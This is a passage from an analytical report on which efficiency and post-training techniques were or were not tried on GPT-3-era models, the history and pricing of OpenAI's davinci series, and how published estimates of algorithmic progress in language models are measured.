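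Levine and his co-authors gave talkie a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval. It solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a function that encodes text into one that decodes it. So a model that saw no computer programs in training can sometimes solve the simplest tasks, and reinforcement learning would have some correct answers to reward.

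Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to a GPT-3-era model. Talkie did go through reinforcement learning, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging how well it followed instructions. Its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several similar models, including the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM and the 3-billion-parameter GPT-1900. The versions it compares are base models or models tuned for instructions and chat.

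The nearest result uses imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer known as ricdomolm reports fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 recorded attempts at repairing software. The model then fixed an average of 20 bugs in a set of 446, or 4.48%. Its twin, trained on web text, fixed 5.75% after the same fine-tuning. The uncertainties are 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, so the two results are hard to distinguish.

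The difference is surprisingly small for a model whose pretraining text predates the first electronic computers. But both scores are low, and recorded repairs show a model what to do at every step. Under reinforcement learning, the model would have to find the repair itself, which might give the web-trained model a much bigger advantage.

### An experiment that would settle it

OpenAI could test GPT-3 directly. Outsiders could use BLOOM or OPT-175B. A convincing test would compare at least these versions of the same model:

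- the base model with a good chain-of-thought prompt and a majority vote
- the base model fine-tuned on solutions written by people, with no text from newer models
- both starting points after reinforcement learning with correct rewards
- both after the same training with random rewards
- the base model after further pretraining on mathematical text available in 2022, and then reinforcement learning

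The researchers would report pass@k on new problems, with k from 1 to about 1,000, and the share of mixed groups during training. The random-reward runs would show how much of the gain comes from format and habit. Repeating the test on OPT models from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters would show how the gain changes with model size.

Testing the role of pretraining data would be cheaper with Talkie and its twin. talkie-lm offers the twin for this kind of controlled comparison on its *talkie 13b* page. Levine and colleagues were also training a GPT-3-level model on old text in April 2026 and hoped to release it that summer.

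Repeating the Qwen3-4B run above on a 175-billion-parameter model would take about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. With 460 steps, 128 problems a step and eight answers of 1,000 tokens to each problem, the run would generate 470 million tokens. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters, so the total would be about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With 64 answers to each problem, the run would take 1.7% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

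Reinforcement learning looks more demanding when measured in GPU time, because generating answers leaves much of the hardware idle. *General-Reasoner* used 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about four days to train a 14-billion-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to size, one run on a 175-billion-parameter model would take about 38,000 GPU-hours, and the full comparison would take several times that. A university would find it hard to justify the expense for a study of an obsolete model, which may be why no one has done it.

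Mistakes in the set-up could also produce a false negative. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that the training software left dropout switched on while the model wrote its answers. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. With it on, the model could not produce correct answers even in the first round. Meta pretrained OPT with dropout, so anyone using OPT would have to check for the same fault.

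Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives broader reasons to doubt that any single experiment could isolate the effect of RLVR. RLVR comes last, after long stages of data selection and pretraining, and each of these could explain a difference between models. Its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those in training, and there is no agreed way to measure that benefit. The essay says that RLVR probably works badly or not at all below some scale, but that the evidence is only suggestive. The mixed-group calculation supports that view, though the threshold depends on the task. GPT-J was above it for common-sense questions, but only barely for school maths.

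### No longer a cheap extra

A run using 0.2% as much compute as pretraining would be in keeping with older practice. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, counting only the final runs. Reasoning training changed that from late 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, if pretraining compute stayed fixed. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than another year. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

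This affects how much compute a CEG saves. Ho and Berg assumed that the reasoning models they studied used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. At 20%, a CEG of 10 reduces total training compute by a factor of 8.3. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining and the CEG were still 10, the reduction would be a factor of 5. Developers presumably use the extra compute because it brings a larger gain, but Ho and Berg's estimate covers only the early models, which used less.

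## Which gains reached GPT-3-era models, which did not, and why?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, browse the web and rate maths solutions, and probably made the model much cheaper to serve. Other researchers tried most kinds of compression on OPT-175B and BLOOM. There are no known tests of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, grouped-query attention and several other methods at GPT-3's size. Most of these methods became popular in 2023 or later, when it was already cheaper to get the same ability from a new model.

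### The record, technique by technique

In the table, "unknown" means that only OpenAI or its licensee Microsoft could have used the technique on GPT-3, and it is unclear whether either did. The last column is not based on a systematic search for tests, so tests on the models it lists may exist. "Large open models" are those with more than 100 billion parameters.

| Technique | GPT-3 itself | Open model above 100 billion parameters | Smaller contemporary | Not looked up (nearest result) |
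|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching, paged KV cache | Probably, in private | vLLM on OPT-175B | vLLM on OPT-13B and OPT-66B | – |
| Speculative decoding | Unknown | – | – | Large open models, smaller models |
| 8-bit weights and activations | Unknown | SmoothQuant on OPT-175B, LLM.int8() on BLOOM | OPT-6.7B | – |
| 3- and 4-bit weights | Unknown | GPTQ on OPT-175B and BLOOM | GPTQ on smaller OPT models | – |
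| Pruning | Unknown | SparseGPT on OPT-175B | SparseGPT on smaller OPT models | – |
| Skipping neurons and heads | Unknown | Deja Vu on OPT-175B | – | Smaller models |
| Teaching a smaller model | Symbolic Knowledge Distillation | – | – | Open models as teachers |
| Learning from a newer model's text | Unknown | – | GPT-J and Pythia, on maths solutions | Large open models |
| Grouped or latent attention | Unknown | – | – | All open models (T5-XXL, Llama-2-7B) |
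| Longer context | Unknown | – | – | All open models (LLaMA) |
| Further pretraining on selected text | Unknown | – | Codex, from GPT-3 versions up to 12 billion | Large open models (PaLM) |
| Chain of thought | – | – | GPT-J | GPT-3, large open models (PaLM) |
| Trained verifier | Verifiers for school maths | – | GPT-3's 6-billion version | Open models |
| Many attempts with a checker | – | – | Pythia, Codex | GPT-3, large open models |
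| Tools | WebGPT | – | Toolformer, from GPT-J | Large open models |
| Agent scaffolds | – | – | – | All (GPT-3.5) |
| Power sampling | – | – | – | All (Qwen) |
| Instruction tuning | InstructGPT | OPT-IML, BLOOMZ | OPT-IML at 30 billion | – |
| RLHF | InstructGPT | – | InstructGPT at 1.3 billion | Open models |
| LoRA | Microsoft's original tests | – | – | Open models |
| Recent fine-tuning recipes | Unknown | – | – | All open models (Llama 3.1 8B) |
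| Training on its own correct solutions | Unknown | – | STaR, from GPT-J | Large open models (a DeepMind 70B model) |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | Unknown | – | – | All open models (Mistral-7B) |

The evidence for GPT-3 itself is mostly about fine-tuning, while the evidence for large open models is mostly about serving and compression. This is because OpenAI had GPT-3's weights but little reason to publish how it cut its costs. Academics had access to OPT and BLOOM, and could compress such models in hours on one GPU, but retraining them takes a cluster.

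### What OpenAI made from GPT-3

OpenAI sold the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 under the name davinci. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the family tree of its successors from OpenAI's documentation. The prices below are per million tokens, and both the prices and the dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

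| Model | How OpenAI made it | Last listed price | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining only | $20 | 4 January 2024 |
| code-cushman-001 | GPT-3 trained further on code | – | 23 March 2023 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci fine-tuned on good answers | $20 | 4 January 2024 |
| code-davinci-002 | Training on text and code; starting weights unknown | – | Listed twice: 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024 |
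| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 fine-tuned on good answers | $20 | 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 improved with RLHF | $20 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 adapted for chat | $2 at launch | 23 October 2026, for the last version |
| davinci-002 | Not stated; replaced davinci and the smaller curie | $2 | 28 September 2026 |

The models OpenAI offered customers as InstructGPT weren't quite the ones in its paper. The online post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model answers that contractors rated 7 out of 7, rather than using RLHF, as was commonly believed. According to a comment under the post, OpenAI's Jan Leike said those answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. The method was therefore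 partly distillation, possibly from models trained with RLHF.

Text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF. Ye and colleagues compared it with text-davinci-002 on 21 language-understanding datasets and found that it performed similarly on most tasks but worse at sentiment classification and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. This fits the InstructGPT paper, where preference training improved human ratings more than test scores.

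### Is GPT-3.5 still GPT-3?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-3.5 started from GPT-3's weights. Ye and colleagues call code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 series, a descendant of GPT-3, but they connect the two series with a dashed arrow because OpenAI hasn't documented how the training of the two differed.

GPT-3.5 seems more likely to have been pretrained from scratch than continued from an older model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement, the company had rebuilt its whole training system and trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of it. Pretraining a new model would test the system more thoroughly than continuing an old one, and OpenAI had already found with Codex that starting from GPT-3 gave no better final result. However, the word "trained" in the announcement could describe either.

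Whether GPT-3.5 had its own pretraining run affects how to interpret text-davinci-002's results, including its chain-of-thought scores. If GPT-3.5 did, part of its lead over GPT-3 came from pretraining.

Although OpenAI calls davinci-002 a GPT-3 base model, it can't simply be the old davinci with extra training, because it has fewer parameters. Microsoft's *davinci-002* page describes it as smaller and faster than the models it replaced. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, its training data runs to September 2021 and it can write up to 16,384 tokens.

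### What the price cuts suggest

OpenAI's first paid plans, which took effect in October 2020, included 2 million tokens for $100 a month and 10 million for $400, or $50 and $40 per million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*. By 2022 davinci cost $60 per million tokens, and OpenAI cut this to $20 that September. In *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*, Angela (2022) wrote for OpenAI that its teams had made the models more efficient to run. The price of davinci fell by two thirds but that of ada, the smallest model, fell by only half, so the saving may have been greater for large models.

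In March 2023 OpenAI launched gpt-3.5-turbo at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the lower price to "system-wide optimizations" that had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December, but doesn't specify them. They could include better batching, quantization and a smaller model, the last of which Ye and colleagues suspected.

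These price cuts are the best evidence of private gains on GPT-3 itself, but they are weak evidence because prices also reflect competition, profit margins and newer GPUs. Still, a threefold cut in the cost of serving davinci is well within what continuous batching and better memory management achieved in published tests, so OpenAI probably used at least some of these techniques.

People who had customised GPT-3 got less out of it. The September 2022 cut excluded fine-tuned models, and the last price for using a fine-tuned davinci was $120, six times that of the ordinary one. (OpenAI's page prints this as a price per thousand tokens, evidently a slip for per million.)

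### Retirement

OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire the old models six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* attributes the decision to the company's growing investment in the chat interface and its wish to make better use of its computing capacity. The chat interface, then about four months old, already accounted for 97% of GPT usage through the API.

OpenAI planned to switch applications that requested davinci to davinci-002 automatically on 4 January 2024. Researchers who reran an old script after that date may have tested a different model under the old name. Customers with fine-tuned versions of davinci had to fine-tune a newer base model, which OpenAI acknowledged was hard on them. Microsoft apparently kept the original davinci on its Azure service until June 2024.

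The replacements lasted less than three years. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning runs on davinci-002 in October 2024. It scheduled the last three models on the old text-completion interface (davinci-002, the smaller babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) to shut down on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's later list doesn't include them among upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it kept to the schedule. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, so an individual customer might still have access.

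### A new model instead of an improved one

How much would it cost to build GPT-3's abilities again from nothing? An estimate posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 suggests that OpenAI could by then have done it with about 170 times less pretraining compute. The post multiplies five factors, each a median guess:

- the modern version of the transformer design: 2.5
- mixture of experts: 2.5
- OpenAI's unpublished improvements: 3.5
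- a better balance of parameters and tokens: 3
- better-chosen training text: 2.2

The product is about 144. The post samples each factor from a probability distribution, and the median result is 170.

Much of this is guesswork. The third factor, which excludes gains from finding the best balance of parameters and tokens, has an 80% range of 1.5 to 13. The only evidence for it is OpenAI's price cuts, the slow progress of its rivals and the movement of researchers between companies.

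The figure for the transformer design comes from tests on models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. Those tests showed a sixfold gain, which the post lowers to 2.5-fold because such gains often shrink at larger scale. Nobody had trained a model to check the total, and the post's author says they have no experience training language models.

A commenter argued that most of the supposed algorithmic progress is illusory. Before 2022, according to the commenter, nobody had searched for the combination of model size and data that reaches a given prediction quality with the least compute. The commenter said that, compared on that basis, designs had improved about sixfold since GPT-3, excluding mixture of experts, and that little improvement was left to find. The author replied that this comparison would miss improvements in data. If the sixfold figure is right, multiplying it by the factor of 3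 for GPT-3's poor balance of parameters and tokens gives a total saving of 18-fold.

Newer base models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K almost vanished when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same task-specific training, which is another reason for caution. Their older group already included LLaMA, which had many of the design improvements, and the study can't show what OpenAI left unpublished. But it doesn't suggest that better training text alone brought a large efficiency gain on those tests.

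The choice between upgrading and replacing doesn't depend much on which estimate is right:

| Job | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| One GRPO run on GPT-3, groups of eight | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| New GPT-3-level model, 170-fold saving | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.6% |
| InstructGPT's fine-tuning | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8% |
| Converting GPT-3 to grouped-query attention | 1.6 × 10²² | 5% |
| New GPT-3-level model, 18-fold saving | 1.7 × 10²² | 6% |
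| New GPT-3-level model, better balance only | 1.1 × 10²³ | 35% |
| Preparing GPT-3 with 220 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics | 2.3 × 10²³ | 73% |
| Pretraining Olmo 3 7B on 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 80% |

If the 170-fold estimate is right, OpenAI could train a new model with a third of the compute it once used to fine-tune the old one. If the 18-fold estimate is right, a new model would take about as much compute as converting GPT-3's attention, and would have the better attention from the start.

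The new model would also be smaller. The version with only a better balance between parameters and training data has 30 billion parameters and needs about a sixth of GPT-3's computation per token. This saves 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so after about 380 billion tokens the savings would equal the computation used to train it. A service with 300 million users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, would process that many tokens in about 30 hours.

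Olmo 3 7B, a current open model, took nearly as much compute to train as GPT-3. It needs 4% of GPT-3's computation per token and was a suitable base for reasoning training. Its developers used better methods to aim well above GPT-3's level rather than to match it with a hundredth of the compute, so the model doesn't test the 170-fold figure.

A new model needs data, staff and trial runs as well as compute, while upgrading an existing model can keep an application working as its users expect. For someone with a trained model, no training team and a few thousand requests a day, 4-bit weights or a LoRA module could still be the better choice.

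### Why the gaps remain

GPT-3 missed some gains because its weights were closed, and those gaps became permanent when OpenAI shut davinci down in January 2024, months before it released its first reasoning model. Closed weights don't explain the gaps for OPT, BLOOM and GPT-J, which outsiders can retrain.

Some later methods work poorly on GPT-3-era models, and preparing a model for them can require more training than the method itself, as with the 220 billion preparatory tokens in the table.

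Researchers also have little scientific incentive to test newer methods on old models. A reinforcement learning experiment on a recent 7-billion-parameter model costs less than one on BLOOM and interests reviewers more. How much an old model could gain matters mainly to people who study the history of AI progress, and few of them have the computing resources to find out.

But the low price of replacement models probably matters most, because it also removes the commercial reason to upgrade davinci. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer cost 2.4 cents on davinci at its last price, and would cost 0.044 cents on Luna, about 55 times less. Even if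 Luna first reasoned for 2,000 tokens, billed as output, it would be about eight times cheaper. An upgrade would therefore have had to make davinci 8 to 55 times cheaper just to match Luna's price, and davinci would still have been the weaker model.

### Which untried gains are worth testing?

The ranking below is a judgement. Methods rank higher if their likely gain is large and researchers could test them on open weights without retraining a model almost from scratch.

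| Rank | Method | Likely gain on a GPT-3-sized model | Test on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Large in school maths, small in programming | Cheap on GPT-J; expensive but possible on OPT-175B or BLOOM |
| 2 | A recent fine-tuning recipe, without text from newer models | Moderate, mostly in following instructions and answer formats | Good, with OPT-IML and BLOOMZ for comparison |
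| 3 | Speculative decoding | Two to three times faster for single requests, with the same output distribution | Very easy, with OPT-6.7B drafting for OPT-175B |
| 4 | Grouped-query attention | A cache about a twelfth of the size, so larger batches | Affordable on GPT-NeoX-20B, expensive at full size |
| 5 | Longer context | Large for long documents, little elsewhere | Easy on GPT-NeoX-20B, but only OPT has GPT-3's kind of position table |
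| 6 | Power sampling | Small, and possibly negative | Easy, because it needs no training |

Someone who cares only about serving costs would rank grouped-query attention first. The table leaves out both fine-tuning on a modern model's reasoning and further pretraining on code and mathematics. They would probably help a lot, but the results would mostly reflect the teacher model and the new data.

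## What do published estimates of algorithmic progress count, and what do they leave out?

In most published estimates, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. The best-known figure, 3, covers only pretraining. Higher figures come from the benchmark scores of finished models, which also reflect post-training, but the compute used for post-training is mostly missing from the data. More efficient serving and compression don't affect any of these estimates, because they change the resources needed to run a model, not to train it.

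### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method follows the least compute that reaches a fixed capability:

1. Choose a threshold, such as a score of 40 on an index of benchmarks.
2. List the models that reach it in order of release, with their training compute.
3. Keep only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope gives the rate.

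If the first model to pass the threshold took 10²⁵ FLOP and another passed it two years later with 10²³, the rate of progress is tenfold a year.

Few models remain after step 3, so one unusual pair can determine the estimate. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply a gain of about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year, but OpenAI probably already had more efficient methods than xAI.

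The second method fits one formula to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. Their measure was the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. In simplified notation, their preferred formula is

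loss = (A / N^a) × e^(−r(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^b) × e^(−s(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference date. The remaining constants are fitted to the data. Without the two exponential factors, the equation is an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as models and datasets grow. The factors let the loss fall over time even if N and D stay the same.

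Better methods have the same effect as doubling the parameters after T_N = (a/r) × ln 2 years, and the same effect as doubling the data after T_D = (b/s) × ln 2 years. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the time T in which they do the work of a doubling of compute follows from

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every 8 months.

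Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. A later calculation with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to 1.5–64.

The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimated rate in either direction, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

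The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023. No pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years and mattered more. For the step from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, Ho and colleagues attribute 81% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 19% to better methods.

The estimates exclude, by design, post-training enhancements such as chain-of-thought prompting and better fine-tuning. A measure based on loss would capture these poorly anyway, because training a model to answer requests doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting Wikipedia text and may make it worse. The formula also can't distinguish gains from better training text from gains from better use of the same text.

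### Estimates from benchmark scores

Later estimates mostly replace loss with benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho wrote with other colleagues, puts models on a common capability scale and fits

capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

The slope k comes from model families such as Llama, whose developers trained several sizes in much the same way. The term b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. The yearly gain is 10^((yearly rise in b) / k). If b rises by 8 points in a year, the gain is 6.3-fold when k is 10 and 22-fold when k is 6. Few model families are suitable for estimating k, so both k and the yearly gain are uncertain.

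MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the least-compute method to models from 2023 to 2025, fitting a separate line at each of several capability levels. The median rate is 16× per year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60×. The rates vary widely between levels, and one level gave 30,000×. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, gives 20× as his overall estimate.

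The table also includes a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and a guess by Anson Ho in his February 2026 post for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Data and method | Factor per year | Interval | Post-training gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on test text, 2012–2023; fitted formula | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | None |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025, main method | Benchmark index; fitted formula | 6 | 2 to 50, across model families | Some |
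| *Rosetta Stone*, alternative regression | Benchmark index; fitted formula | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) | Some |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct method | Benchmark index; least compute | 10 | 2 to 400, across results | Some |
| MIRI, 2025 | Benchmark index, 2023–2025; least compute | 20 (data alone: 16 to 60) | 2 to 200 (80%) | Some |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted formula | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) | Some |
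| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | Meant to include all |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's post is about how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Later models can be distilled, meaning trained on the first model's output, so catching up may be much faster than progress at the frontier. The main method in *Rosetta Stone* leaves out models known to be distilled, which should make its rate lower.

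Developers have also learned to prepare models for popular benchmarks. Ho thinks this is a reason to lower the estimates, but only slightly, because the models improve on other tasks too.

### The missing compute

"Some" in the last column marks estimates that compare finished models' benchmark scores with the compute used to train them. The scores reflect instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and often long reasoning, but the compute figures cover mostly pretraining, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use after it.

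Counting only pretraining compute makes little difference for older models such as InstructGPT. But for a model like Grok 4, which used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it halves the apparent training compute and so doubles the apparent efficiency gain over an older model.

The missing data also make it impossible to estimate a separate rate for post-training. The only published annual figure seems to be a factor of 3 in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. Davidson and colleagues give factors of 5 to 30 per technique, and Ho and Berg give a factor of 10 for reasoning training, but these are one-time gains, not annual rates.

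### GPT-3 against gpt-oss-20b

Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with its gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025 that took about the same amount of compute to train but scores much higher on MMLU. Using OpenAI's non-reasoning models to convert the difference in scores into compute gives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Over the just over five years between the two models, that compounds to between 37-fold and 4,300-fold.

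This comparison is the most relevant one for GPT-3, but it combines nearly every kind of gain in this report. Gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts that uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token. By the 6N rule, GPT-3's training compute would be enough to train it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. OpenAI also had five more years to improve the training text, and it trained the model to reason before answering. OpenAI may also have used text from stronger models.

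GPT-3 had no preparation for the test. To measure the gains from pretraining fairly, one would first have to give it the kind of practice that removed newer base models' lead in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study. Much of the difference in scores might then disappear, though OPT-30B reached only 43% after instruction tuning, far below the scores of current models.

Another bias makes the estimated gain too small. OpenAI's later non-reasoning models had better methods as well as more compute, so their scores rise faster than they would have from compute alone. The estimate therefore equates a given difference in scores with too little compute.

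The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to run the models. Gpt-oss-20b needs about a fiftieth as much computation per token as GPT-3, but it generates many more tokens when it reasons.

### Rebuilding the gains from their parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a small model of 3.6 million parameters. It was a Transformer, the attention-based design that GPT-3 and nearly all later language models share. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

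| Newer component | Older component | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GELU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Fixed wave patterns | 1.44 |
| Normalising before each block | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains overlap. Four of the changes should together have reduced compute by a factor of 3.55, but a model with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute. A component chosen for a modern design may work badly with older parts, and vice versa, so testing changes one at a time can exaggerate what each contributes.

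Next, Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and fitted

loss − 1.9 = A / C^a

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM.

This small difference in exponents makes the Transformer's advantage grow with compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the gain rises as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C. With an early Transformer, whose exponent was 0.089, it rises about 2.1-fold. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues call this a scale-dependent gain. By contrast,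 the component changes in the table gave about the same gain at every size they tried.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a GPT-2-style model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold or more for the Transformer at large scale. The larger figure comes from other people's work, so this evidence isn't entirely independent. One of the three improvements is FlashAttention, which saves time but not arithmetic, so the 3.5-fold gain can't be purely a saving in FLOP.

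### From tiny models to 10²² FLOP

To explain the historical total, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. They multiplied three factors:

- replacing LSTMs with Transformers: 352
- balancing parameters and training tokens as the Chinchilla study recommends, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues did in 2020: 3.7
- mixture of experts and the smaller changes together: 2.6

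The product is about 3,360. The first two factors, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of it when measured in logarithms.

The fitted data begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the largest models in the experiment were tiny, so the extrapolation covers more than five powers of ten, and small errors in the exponents change the total a lot. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves stay fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Tuning is probably the biggest risk, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

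Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate for the Transformer was only 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula assumed that the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so the estimate could capture little of any gain that grows with scale. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but it comes from an older translation experiment that Ho and colleagues cite.) Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with changing exponents, which fitted the historical data almost as well, so that data alone can't settle whether the gains depend on scale.

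Gundlach and colleagues have revised their totals more than once, and other writers often quote the older ones. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises an early version, and Gundlach and colleagues gave another total in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

| Version | Reference point | Total gain over an LSTM | Share from the two scale-dependent changes |
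|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, as Forethought and MIT FutureTech report it | 2025, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 21,400 | 91% |
| Conference abstract | 2023 | 6,930 | Close to 90% |
| Current version | 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360 | 88% |

The 21,400 figure refers to a later year and a larger amount of compute than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, so the two match less closely than they appear to. The other two totals describe the same year, and one is half the other. Apparently the total depends a good deal on details of the experiment, while the share from scale-dependent changes hardly changes.

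The comparison in the current version also uses mismatched dates. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360-fold gain with the 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues and find a 6.5-fold gap. They treat both as gains from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated theirs from 2014. At a halving time of 8 months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be nearly 28-fold.

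### Progress without new ideas

An efficiency gain that grows with scale can make algorithms seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. If a developer trains the same kind of Transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, roughly the growth rate for notable models, its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over the previous year's Transformer doesn't grow.

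The gains are therefore much smaller for anyone whose compute stays fixed. Forethought calculates from the early version that holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP shrinks the 21,400-fold gain to 155-fold. It treats both as gains since 2017, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Starting from 2012, as Gundlach and colleagues do for annual rates, would make both doubling times considerably longer.

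GPT-3 is already a Transformer, so the factor of 352 doesn't apply to it. The factor for rebalancing applies, but is smaller than the published figure. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives 11 at GPT-3's training compute if the developer followed Kaplan and colleagues exactly, which would have meant about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI chose a smaller model and more text, and with GPT-3's real figures the same formula gives a gain of about 3.

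Including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts and at most 1.3 for the smaller changes, the total improvement on GPT-3 is about eightfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows a similar amount, a tenfold gain since 2018, for changes to the core learning algorithm. The range from the comparison with gpt-oss-20b is far higher, but it also includes better data and post-training.

### What the experiments left out

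Forethought's main objection concerns mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. They instead used a constant factor of 2 from older papers. Two later studies found larger gains that grow with compute, but they disagree about the size, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. The objection therefore strengthens the paper's main conclusion but makes its individual numbers less trustworthy.

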